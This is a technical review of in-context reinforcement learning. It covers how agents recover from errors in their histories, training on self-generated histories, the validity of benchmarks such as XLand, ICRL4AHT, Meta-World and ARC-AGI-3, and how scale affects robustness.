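Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated the two. Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up the correct entry for each slot. They took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value and saved the history and the state of the plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from that point with different versions of the history. The experiment measured recovery as the share of the next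 few unfinished slots, usually three, that held the right value at the end.

| Version of the history | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| Neutral note added | 51% |
| Truthful note added, naming the error and the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two versions, the note and the rewritten history, contain the same correct value, but the note helped while the rewritten history did worse than leaving the error alone. A model that only copied values from its context should have gained from both. The results probably differ because the rewritten history marks the slot as finished, so the model doesn't return to it. This can't fully explain the loss, because most of it came from other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

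The note's benefit is also narrower than it looks, because about three-quarters of it came from the slot the note named, where the model had been given the answer. The note and the rewritten entry differed in more than truthfulness, since the note appeared as a user message and the entry as the agent's own action.

Their second experiment changed the state of the world as well as the agent's history. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, they stopped an agent just after it had written to a database, then independently chose whether the change was actually in the database and whether the agent's history reported success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks that the two models went on to complete.

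| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |

In both rows, the accurate report led to more completed tasks. The pattern held clearly in six of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues tested. Part of the effect may come from wording, because the failure message also included a statement that no data had changed, and the success message had no equivalent.

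Removing a mistake from an agent's history is therefore safe only if the mistake changed nothing outside the history, or if somebody also repairs what it changed. Otherwise the mistake should stay in the record with a correction beside it. Writing that correction requires the right value, which a program that shortens or repairs histories automatically often lacks. *Feedback That Backfires* points out that clearing the context also discards the diagnosis of what went wrong.

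### Training on the model's own histories

Editing the context treats the symptoms. A model can also learn to cope with its own mistakes if its training data contains them. The standard method for control tasks is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, from Ross and colleagues:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
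4. Add these labelled states to the data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

The expert's answers show the model how to recover from its own errors. After enough rounds, the bound on lost reward relative to the expert becomes roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the data collected along the way, and $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. In Darkroom $u$ is 2, so with an error rate of 1% the bound is about 0.4 over 20 steps, plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the episode. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

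Ortega and colleagues use a similar procedure, called counterfactual teaching, to prevent self-delusion. The model samples an action, which goes into its history. An expert who knows the task then reveals its own choice, and the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to that choice. In the corridor, the goal's location no longer affects the model's random first step, so the model learns that its own steps are not evidence of where the goal is.

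This needs an expert who can respond during training, because a recording can't continue once the model has chosen a different action. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends training on recordings first, where the model can learn the structure of the task, and then removing the delusion with a smaller amount of live training.

*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to DPT-style models. Such a model trains on histories collected by another policy, but at test time it conditions on histories it generates itself. This mismatch made Lin and colleagues' bound so loose for DPT. Wang and colleagues therefore train in two phases. A fixed policy generates all the histories in the first phase and a third of them in the second, when the current version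 of the model generates the rest. All the histories are labelled with the optimal actions.

They bound the loss at test time by the training loss plus a penalty for the mismatch. If $\kappa$ is the share of histories from the fixed policy, the penalty is proportional to

$$T\big[\kappa\, W(\text{fixed policy}, \text{final model}) + (1-\kappa)\, W(\text{recent model}, \text{final model})\big]$$

where $W$ is a distance between the histories that two policies produce. As training settles down, the recent model and the final one become nearly the same and the second term shrinks. A $\kappa$ of zero would give the smallest penalty, but running the model to produce histories is slower than running a simple policy.

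In the experiments, switching to mixed histories after 50 of 130 training rounds produced a better model than never switching. The trained models also had lower regret over 100 steps than standard algorithms such as UCB and Thompson sampling on bandit, pricing and stock-ordering problems. In all of these problems, an action affects the immediate reward but not the next state, so a mistake can't put the agent in a worse state. The experiments therefore show that the method corrects the mismatch in histories, but they don't test it against physical drift.

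A model can also get stuck when its own actions produce no evidence about which task it is in, and mixed histories don't prevent this. Suppose there are two equally common tasks, and the reward for an action $a$ is $-(a-1)^2$ in one and $-(a+1)^2$ in the other. A model trained with squared error predicts the average of the two optimal actions, which is 0. The reward there is −1 in both tasks, so the model can't tell them apart and chooses 0 again on every later step. Wang and colleagues prove that such cases exist in linear bandits and pricing. They never saw one in their experiments, and they argue that small random errors in the trained network's actions provide enough exploration to escape.

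Both DAgger and mixed training need correct labels for histories that nobody chose in advance. For DPT, the label is the optimal action, which is often available in a simulator. For AD, the label would be the action the source algorithm would take given the model's history. UCB can compute that action from its counts and averages, but a source algorithm that is itself a neural network would first have to be trained separately on each history the model produces.

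## Which benchmarks expose these failures, and how far can they be trusted?

A flat return curve can mean that a model failed to learn, or that the test left even a good learner no room to improve. A high score is also ambiguous, because a model may get one without using its history. Several benchmarks in this field have one of these problems.

### What a valid test needs

No single observation should identify the task, or the model will have no need of its history.

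In a useful benchmark, adaptation must also raise the return that a player can reach. Comparing a player that knows the task from the start with the best player that carries nothing over between episodes would measure this. In the earlier Darkroom example, the gap between them was nearly 14 points per episode. If the two earned the same, even a perfect learner's return would not improve across episodes. Most papers instead compare learners with random play and a demonstrator, which doesn't measure this gap.

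The test tasks have to differ from the training tasks in the respect that researchers want to study. Researchers also need to report results for each episode, since an average across episodes can hide a lack of learning.

### XLand: many tasks, one kind of world

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) provides gridworlds that run fast enough to make very large numbers of tasks practical. Each task combines a goal with rules that the agent can't see. For example, putting a ball beside a square might turn both into a key, and the goal might be to pick up the key. The agent sees only the 5-by-5 patch around it and gets a reward only for reaching the goal. Objects move at every reset, so the agent has to remember the rule rather than its old route.

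Each task is a binary tree with the goal at the root and the rules below it. The suite includes four ready-made sets of a million tasks each, from trivial to highly diverse. It therefore meets the first two conditions well, and it has far more tasks than most of the studies described so far used.

*XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) used it to record training data for in-context learners. The dataset covers 28,876 tasks with up to nine rules each, and contains 2.5 billion episodes and 112.6 billion steps. Collecting it took 50,000 GPU hours. A simpler companion set has 10,000 tasks without rules.

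AD was tested on 1,024 unseen tasks for 500 episodes each. After training on the simpler set, its return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 during testing. The source algorithm had finished at 0.915 on average on its own tasks, so AD closed roughly a fifth of the gap between its starting return and that score. After training on the larger set, AD reached similar returns but improved faster.

This is real in-context learning, but the low final score doesn't measure generalization alone. AD also did poorly on its own training tasks when they had many rules. A model that hasn't learned its training tasks will probably fail on new ones too, whatever its ability to generalize.

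The training histories also have weaknesses. The source algorithm, PPO, often failed on hard tasks when trained from scratch, so Nikulin and colleagues first trained it on 65,000 tasks with the rules visible, then hid the rules and recorded its further training on each task. As a result, many histories start from a high return and contain little improvement for AD to imitate. PPO also learned from 8,192 copies of a task at once, but each saved history follows only one copy. The Dark Key-to-Door data of Ma and colleagues has the same weakness.

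DPT showed no in-context learning even on the trivial tasks. Nikulin and colleagues attribute this to partial observability. Standard DPT chooses an action from the current observation and an unordered set of past interactions. If the key was in view three steps ago but isn't now, the model has no reliable record of where it was last seen. DPT's failure here is evidence about the design of its input, but provides little evidence about whether it can infer a task.

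The test tasks are new combinations of rules, but they share the tree structure, observations and actions of the training tasks, and all the histories come from single-room grids. A good score would therefore not show that a model could handle a different kind of world.

### ICRL4AHT: cooking with an unfamiliar partner

ICRL4AHT, the cooperative cooking benchmark from Jing and colleagues, tests adaptation to an unknown partner instead of an unknown goal. Two cooks share a kitchen in the game OvercookedV2, and each sees a 5-by-5 area. They put three ingredients in a pot, wait 20 steps, then plate the dish and deliver it. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The recipe can change after each correct delivery, and in some kitchens a cook has to press a button to see it, which deducts 5 points.

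The partner's policy stays fixed throughout a run, so the learner could in principle learn the partner's habits and adjust. To create the training data, Jing and colleagues first trained 80 partners by reinforcement learning. They then used PPO to learn to play with every partner in each kitchen, which produced about 1.2 billion steps of learning histories. They kept the 150 million steps from the runs with the highest final returns and the most improvement.

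The test partners are hand-written programs of four types:

- **Recipe-aware** partners look up the recipe but get little done alone.
- **Territory** partners work mainly in their own part of the kitchen.
- **Assembly-line** partners handle particular stages of the work.
- **Utility-greedy** partners do whatever seems most valuable at the moment, and can run a kitchen alone.

Each type has five settings, and every test lasts 100 episodes. The table gives average returns in four of the eight test kitchens, in the order AD / DPT / random play. The first three kitchens also appeared in training.

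| Partner | Coord simple | Test wide | Demo wide | Cramped down (new kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | 0.0 / 0.0 / −4.6 | −18.0 / −23.4 / 0.0 | −3.2 / 1.0 / 0.0 | −0.3 / 0.0 / −1.0 |
| Territory | 0.0 / 0.0 / −5.0 | −3.6 / −11.1 / 0.0 | 3.5 / 9.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Assembly-line | 9.8 / 10.0 / 5.1 | −3.5 / −19.8 / 0.0 | 10.9 / 14.8 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Utility-greedy | 40.0 / 40.0 / 35.2 | −6.3 / −9.3 / 0.0 | 10.8 / 11.5 / 0.8 | 3.3 / 2.3 / 17.9 |

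Over all six familiar kitchens, AD averaged 8.1, DPT 7.4 and random play 7.4. Over the two new kitchens, AD averaged 2.6, DPT 6.9 and random play 8.0. These figures are based on the paper's tables, which don't match some of the averages in its text.

The return curves were flat nearly everywhere, and Jing and colleagues tried several ways to change that:

- **Longer contexts.** They extended the window from 250 steps to 10,000, or about 100 episodes. In the "test wide" kitchen, DPT's average improved from −15.9 with 500 steps to −8.7 with 2,000, while AD's went from −7.9 to −8.8. Neither reached the level of random play, even with 10,000 steps.
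- **Larger models.** They went from 4 layers and 20,000 training steps to 12 wider layers and 100,000 steps. Returns rose modestly in familiar kitchens and less in new ones.
- **A recurrent network.** It changed AD's average by less than 1.5 points in each of the four kitchens tested.
- **The partner's actions as input.** With recipe-aware partners in "test wide", AD improved from −18.0 to −2.2. Its average over the new kitchens fell from 2.6 to −0.5.
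- **Training for return.** An offline meta-RL method, which maximises reward instead of imitating actions, averaged 8.3 in familiar kitchens and 3.4 in new ones.

### When the partner decides the score

Jing and colleagues conclude that current sequence models can't infer a partner's policy under these conditions. Their tables support only a narrower conclusion, because the learner's play hardly affects the score in many cells.

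In 12 of the 24 combinations of familiar kitchen and partner type, AD and DPT both scored exactly 0 or exactly 40, with no variation across the partner's settings. A utility-greedy partner evidently delivers two dishes by itself, which earns 40 points regardless of its teammate. The source algorithm's final return with its training partners also averaged about 40, so there may be little room for improvement.

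The scores of 0 are harder to interpret, because the learner may have failed to help or the partner may have made a delivery impossible in the time available. Scores from a player trained with each test partner would settle this, but the tables compare the models only with one another and with random play.

Small differences from random play can also be misleading. In "coord simple", AD and DPT beat random play by 4.6 to 5.0 points with every type of partner, which is about the penalty for pressing the recipe button once per episode. The models may just have pressed the button less often.

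"Test wide" and "demo wide" are more informative because the learner's actions clearly matter there. In "demo wide", random play earned almost nothing even with the most capable partners, while AD and DPT earned about 11, so both had learned something useful about cooking.

In "test wide", scoring far below random play also takes some skill. Random play scored 0.0 with every partner, presumably because it never finished a dish. To lose 18 points per episode, a team has to deliver, on average, nearly one more wrong dish than right ones. A fixed policy could also deliver more wrong dishes than right ones. Suppose a team always cooks the same one of two equally likely recipes and delivers two dishes per episode. The target changes only after a correct delivery, so if the team starts with the wrong recipe, it gets both dishes wrong. Averaged over both possible starting targets, the team loses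 10 points per episode.

The small "cramped down" kitchen gives the clearest evidence of harm. A utility-greedy partner earned 17.9 beside a random player but only 3.3 beside AD and 2.3 beside DPT. The trained models probably got in its way. In the training version of this kitchen, the pot and the serving area were swapped.

That failure is unsurprising given the training data. The models tested in "cramped down" had trained in one other kitchen, so they never had to learn to adapt their play to a new layout. Eighty partners are also few compared with the thousands of tasks other models needed to generalize. None of the checks above varied the number of kitchens or partners, so too little variety remains a plausible cause of the flat curves.

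DPT also had the handicap that hurt it in XLand. It saw only a 5-by-5 area, and its context grew only at the end of each episode, so it couldn't remember a recipe it had seen a few steps earlier. AD didn't have this problem, but its curves were also flat.

Another control gives the best evidence of a more general failure. Jing and colleagues also tested both models with held-out partners trained by reinforcement learning, like those in the training data. Returns were somewhat higher but still did not improve strongly during a run, so the models failed to adapt even to fairly familiar partners. It is still unknown how much they could have gained by adapting.

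### Meta-World and the moving goal

A mistake in the test protocol can remove the benefit of learning. Meta-World's ML1 protocol tests whether a robot arm can adapt to an unknown goal position within one task, such as pushing an object to a particular spot. If the goal moves between episodes, what the robot learned about it in the first episode is useless in the second.

Polubarov and colleagues found that the goal moved between resets in the data and tests of two earlier models, Vintix and REGENT. Both had inherited this set-up from JAT, an older multi-task model. With this set-up, even a perfect learner could not use the goal's position in one episode to find it in the next.

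Vintix II keeps the goal fixed across resets in both training and testing. This makes the test valid but also harder, because the training data contains orders of magnitude fewer goal positions than it would with a new goal in every episode. The Meta-World data has 670,000 episodes from 45 tasks, so a new goal in each episode would have given up to about 15,000 goal positions per task.

Scores from before and after the correction therefore measure different things. The older models had more varied training, while Vintix II was given a test in which remembering the goal could help. This limits what we can learn from comparing the Meta-World scores of Vintix, REGENT and Vintix II.

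### Hidden physics that the current state reveals

Another common way to test adaptation is to change gravity, friction or some other physical quantity that the agent can't observe. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* that memory may help the agent little on such tests.

In one hypothetical grid, a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall. An agent on the right side has probably been blown there, so its position already indicates the wind's direction. Once the agent reaches the wall, the wind can't push it further, so knowing the wind no longer helps to predict the next step.

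Their measure, predictive headroom, is the improvement in predicting the next state $s'$ that comes from knowing the hidden quantity $\theta$, when the predictor already knows the current state $s$ and action $a$:

$$I(\theta; s' \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{T_\theta(s' \mid s,a)}{\bar{T}(s' \mid s,a)}\right]$$

$T_\theta$ gives the true transition probabilities. $\bar{T}$ is their average over the values of $\theta$ that are plausible in that state, weighted by how often each value leads there.

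Suppose the wind always pushes the agent one cell left or right. If the agent's position gives no clue to the direction, the headroom is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the position already makes one direction 95% likely, the headroom is 0.20.

Smirnov and colleagues measured headroom in three simulated environments, using 5,000 episodes of random actions in each. In Wind, a hidden wind pushes the agent around a grid. In Resistance, actions fail with a hidden probability. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point. The table shows how much the hidden quantity matters when every value is equally plausible, first in a standard set of states and then in the states the agent visited. The last column shows the headroom, which also accounts for what can be inferred about the hidden quantity from those visited states.

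| Environment | Standard states | Visited states | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Resistance has little headroom because the hidden quantity never makes much difference to the next step. In Wind and Attractor it makes a large difference, but there is still little headroom because the current state already contains most of the evidence about it.

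Resetting the state confirmed this. Moving the agent in Wind to a random position every ten steps raised the headroom from 0.078 to 0.411. In Attractor, moving the point raised the headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143, because the point's velocity still revealed the corner. Setting the velocity to zero as well raised the headroom to 0.473.

A model can do well under altered physics by reacting to its current position and speed, without using its history. In the altered-gravity tests of Vintix, returns rose over several episodes, which is more convincing evidence that the model uses its history than a single score would be.

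The measure has limits as a check on reinforcement learning benchmarks. Smirnov and colleagues trained no policies, and a trained policy would visit different states from a random one. Headroom also concerns prediction, and better predictions don't always improve a learner's returns. For example, knowing the wind exactly doesn't help if the best action is the same in every wind.

### Unfamiliar games for language models

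ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 puzzle games for language-model agents, is the most demanding public test of learning by interaction. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys, undo an action or click a cell, though some games allow only some of these. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. In later levels, it has to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

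The foundation took unusual care to make the games novel. Its designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also checked the games for similarity. Two games would count as too similar if a single program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. Except in the easy opening levels, random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it.

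Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones, because the foundation believes that leading models had already learned its earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for instance, matched numbers to the correct colours in those older puzzles, although its prompt never gave the colour code.

The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the agent needed:

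$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the agent takes and $h$ is the number a typical successful human takes. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, so long blind searches score almost nothing. Later levels count for more than early ones.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of the four leading models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. By late November, GPT-6.2 was at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Other recent models were far behind, including Grok 4.7 at 10.1% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%.

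These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long conversations.

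GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%.

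OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in July for GPT-5.6. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what reached the context. A model that learns well when it keeps its history can therefore score low on ARC-AGI-3 if that history is lost.

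A harness can also include knowledge specific to the games being tested. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one harness, built around a few public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. Keeping games private stops developers from training on them, but not on many similar games.

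The near-perfect scores show that the best language models can explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules without any change to their weights. The scores are weaker evidence of how a model would handle chance or open-ended goals, because the games are deterministic and have definite endings. The benchmark also gives no return curve in the usual sense, because each level differs from the last and is usually harder. A rising number of actions therefore doesn't mean that learning has stopped.

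### What each benchmark can miss

XLand-100B, ICRL4AHT and the corrected Meta-World protocol all keep the task fixed during a run, so detecting slow recovery from a task change requires separate measures such as dynamic regret. The table also includes Darkroom and AnyMDP, which generates the random tasks used to train OmniRL.

| Benchmark | Failure it can expose | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Darkroom | Fixed policy, forgotten failures | Test goals usually lie among training goals |
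| AnyMDP | Too few training tasks | Numbered states lack the regularities of physical space |
| XLand-MiniGrid and XLand-100B | Unfamiliar rules, stalled exploration | A low score may mean that the model never learned its training tasks |
| ICRL4AHT | Fixed policy with an unfamiliar partner | The partner often decides the score, and the best possible score is unknown |
| Meta-World | Unfamiliar goals and manipulation tasks | Older results come from goals that moved between episodes |
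| Randomised physics | Failure to infer hidden conditions | The current state may already reveal them |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Stalled exploration, lost history | No chance events, no repeated episodes, and little room above the leading scores |

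## Does scale make in-context learners more robust?

On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% to almost 100% within six months of 2026, so we might expect larger models to outgrow the other failures too. But the developers changed much more than size between those models. Finding out what scale contributes takes experiments that vary one quantity at a time, and "scale" can mean at least four things:

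- **Parameters:** the number of weights in the network.
- **Training tasks:** how many tasks the model trains on.
- **Context length:** how much history the model can read.
- **Data per task:** how much experience of each task the training set contains.

Increasing the data per task and increasing the number of tasks can have opposite effects. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, more data per task moved a model trained on few tasks closer to memorising them, while more tasks moved it towards a general method.

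### A higher score or a smaller loss

A robust model loses little when it moves from familiar conditions to new ones. If $J$ is its average score,

$$\text{loss under shift} = J_{\text{familiar}} - J_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose a small model scores 60% on familiar tasks and 45% on new ones, while a large model scores 85% and 60%. The large model is the better choice for both, but its score drops by 25 points on new tasks, compared with 15 for the small model. Its score on familiar tasks is therefore a worse guide to how well it will do on new ones.

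Wang and colleagues trained two versions of OmniRL on different kinds of random tasks. On 16-state tasks, the version trained on Garnet tasks scored 99.0% on new Garnet tasks but only 47.8% on AnyMDP tasks. The version trained on AnyMDP tasks scored 95.3% on AnyMDP tasks and 85.9% on Garnet tasks. It did slightly worse on its own kind of task, but its score fell by only 9 points on the other kind, compared with 51 points for the Garnet version.

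Their experiment on the number of training tasks also lets us calculate a drop in performance under shift. With 100 training tasks, reading the context reduced prediction loss by at least 63 percentage points more on training tasks than on unseen ones. The gap was at least 27 points with 1,000 tasks, about 2 with 10,000 and roughly zero with 128,000. This is good evidence that more training tasks improve robustness, although the unseen tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks.

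### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The main controlled study of scale is DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its Adaptive Agent (AdA) learned by online meta-RL in XLand 2.0, a 3D world that the agent sees through first-person images, with hidden rules like XLand-MiniGrid's. In training, it played each task for one to six episodes of 75 to 300 steps, and a curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard.

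The full single-agent version improved with extra episodes on more than 80% of its test tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did.

The team then varied each kind of scale separately. They tested each agent on 1,000 held-out tasks and reported its median score and its 20th percentile, the score it fell below on a fifth of the tasks.

| What varied | Range | What stayed fixed | Result |
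|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer parameters | 6 million to 265 million | Pool of 25 billion tasks, 1,800-step memory, 75 billion training steps | Scores rose, especially on hard tasks and in later episodes |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | 23 million parameters, pool of 200 million tasks, 25 billion training steps | Scores rose, with the same pattern |
| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | 1,800-step memory, 25 billion training steps | The larger pool gave higher scores, and a 75-million-parameter model gained more than a 23-million one |

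If $y$ is the score as a fraction of what an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks achieves, the results for model size roughly follow a power law:

$$1 - y \approx c\,N^{-b}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and $c$ and $b$ are constants. If $b$ were 0.2, a tenfold increase in size would remove 37% of the shortfall, raising a score of 0.60 to about 0.75. The largest model was only 44 times the size of the smallest, the models were still improving, and each comparison used a single training run per setting.

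Scores after five episodes kept rising as memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200, which is surprising because five episodes last at most 1,500 steps. This may be because an "1,800-step" memory stores only 300 steps directly. Older information has to pass through the network's six layers, and a longer memory gives the agent direct access to more of it.

A longer memory helped only when agents also trained on longer runs of episodes, because otherwise they never had to use it. Agents trained on runs of up to six episodes stopped improving after 13 episodes. Training on runs of up to 24 helped considerably, and helped more with a memory four times as long.

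All 1,000 test tasks came from the training distribution, so a higher 20th percentile means better play on hard tasks, not a smaller drop in performance under distribution shift. One hand-written task gives some evidence about a real shift, because it requires a kind of tool use that is extremely rare in XLand. The player has to push two objects together using a third, since either one is destroyed if the player touches it. People solved this task, but AdA did not.

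### When a bigger network does worse

Every network in the comparison of model sizes trained for the same number of steps, which favours large networks because each of their steps uses more computation. With equal total computation, a 6-million-parameter network could train for 97 billion steps and a 265-million-parameter network for only 5 billion, and the best size was about 57 million parameters. Inefficient code for choosing actions may explain part of the large networks' disadvantage. When only the computation spent on updating the weights was counted, larger networks still did better, though by less than with equal training steps.

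Larger networks can also do worse when the tasks are too simple. The team replaced the varied worlds with one empty room and 5,000 arrangements of objects, but kept the same goals and rules. Scores in the empty room fell once the network had more than 42 million parameters, while scores in the varied worlds kept rising up to 75 million, the largest size tested. The agents in the two settings had different teachers (already trained agents that guided early training), so the room may not explain the whole difference.

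Without a teacher, the 265-million-parameter network did much worse than a 23-million-parameter one. It overtook the smaller network only when a trained 23-million-parameter agent guided its first 4 billion steps. So the larger network could represent a better policy, but reinforcement learning from scratch did not find it.

The team interprets the task-pool result as overfitting, to which large models seem especially prone. But even the "small" pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 sets of goals and rules, giving 200 million tasks, too many to memorise individually. Each task that passed the curriculum's filter got 30 runs of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps could cover at most about 11 million tasks. If the model overfitted, it probably did so to the recurring worlds and sets of goals and rules, and the larger pool helped by supplying more of them.

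Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that model size, memory and task pool help most when they grow together. AdA's experiments support this for model size and task pool but don't settle it for memory, which the team never varied together with either of the others. Hoppmann and Scholz also warn that studies use different benchmarks and measures, which makes it hard to compare AdA's results with those of other agents. Repeating the work also takes a lot of compute, since training the single-agent version took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

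### Rewards on different scales

Adding training tasks can itself stall learning. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) argue that online meta-RL starts to struggle well before it has enough tasks for general learning, partly because the tasks' returns differ in size.

The agent has a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses actions. A standard critic minimises $(Q - y)^2$, where $Q$ is its estimate and $y$ is the target. A 10% error adds 0.01 to the loss on a task where the target is 1, and 10,000 on a task where it is 1,000. Training therefore concentrates on the high-return task, even if the agent has more left to learn on the other. The standard actor loss has a similar bias. Designing tasks with equal maximum returns doesn't prevent this, because the agent learns easy tasks first and then gets higher returns on them than on the others.

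The usual remedy rescales each task's returns separately, which requires a label for every task. Grigsby and colleagues changed the losses instead. Their critic first compresses the target:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(y) = \mathrm{sign}(y)\,\log(1+|y|)$$

It then predicts which of a row of bins contains the compressed value. After compression, a 10% error is a shift of about 0.05 for a target of 1 and 0.10 for a target of 1,000, so neither task dominates. The new actor loss is

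$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\,\mathbb{1}\big\{Q(h,a) > \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(h,a')]\big\}\,\log \pi(a \mid h)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the critic assigns the recorded action $a$ a higher value than the policy's average action, given the history $h$, and 0 otherwise. The actor copies only these better actions, and the size of the advantage makes no difference.

To test the explanation, Grigsby and colleagues trained agents on five Procgen games after multiplying one game's rewards by 100 and dividing another's by 10. With the standard losses, the agent learned the game whose rewards were multiplied but failed to improve on the other four. The new losses were far less affected, though they needed more updates. On 27 memory games whose returns all lie between −1 and 1, the standard and new losses did about equally well, as the explanation predicts.

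After 100 million steps, the new agent succeeded more than twice as often as an earlier RL² agent on Meta-World's 45 training tasks. This result shows better training, but not whether the agent is more robust to new tasks. In BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions, only a few tasks showed higher returns on a second attempt.

A larger network would still minimise the same unbalanced loss, so adding parameters alone can't remove this obstacle. Grigsby and colleagues attribute only part of the difficulty to this imbalance and did not compare model sizes. AD and DPT avoid the problem because their losses depend on action probabilities, not returns.

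### Why there is no scaling law yet

Imitation is limited instead by the supply of recorded experience. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that Vintix II trained on fewer than one token per parameter (710 million steps for 928 million parameters), compared with an optimum of about 20 for language models. By that rule, Vintix II would need 18.6 billion steps, and its existing data would suit a network of only about 35 million parameters. The rule may not apply to robots, since consecutive steps of a robot's movement are probably more repetitive than text.

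A scaling law predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and its data. For language models, a common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other values to experiments. This requires many models that vary $N$ and $D$ separately. If every model is short of data, the last term can dominate and hide the effect of size.

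Comparing Vintix with Vintix II can't isolate the effect of scale, because Polubarov and colleagues changed the training method, model size, context length and dataset at once. A scaling law for in-context learners would also have to include the number of tasks and the length of the context. To describe robustness, it would have to predict scores on unfamiliar tasks.

Some scaling laws for language models include context length. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fits such a law to 12 Llama-2 models on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. Performance depends on training compute and context length, and it levels off once the examples have made the task clear. But the experimenters supplied those examples, whereas a reinforcement learner has to collect its own.

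*Context Scaling* (November 2026) describes the existing scaling laws for context as restricted. No scaling law appears to have been published for in-context reinforcement learning, and the AdA curves are the closest substitute.

### Larger language models

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* includes a small comparison of models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained with its method, ORBIT, and tested on unseen mazes and Mastermind. Success in the third episode rose most with size. First-episode success rose only modestly, and in some cases fell at 14 billion parameters.

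This pattern suggests that larger models made better use of earlier episodes. However, the researchers selected each model's reported checkpoint by its third-episode success, which favours that result. They also left out scores on the training games, so the drop in performance under distribution shift is unknown.

The largest model may explore more in its first episode. Telling it how many episodes remain would test this. AdA received that information, and its first-episode scores were the same whether it had one episode or eight.

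Larger language models can be less vulnerable to one kind of misleading context and more vulnerable to another. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how strongly words in the context influence a model's predictions, using models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As models grew, counterfactual context influenced them less and random context influenced them more, so an average over the two could hide both trends. Greater size did not reduce self-conditioning, although larger models were more accurate overall.

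### Longer tasks for language-model agents

The best-known measure of progress in agents is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

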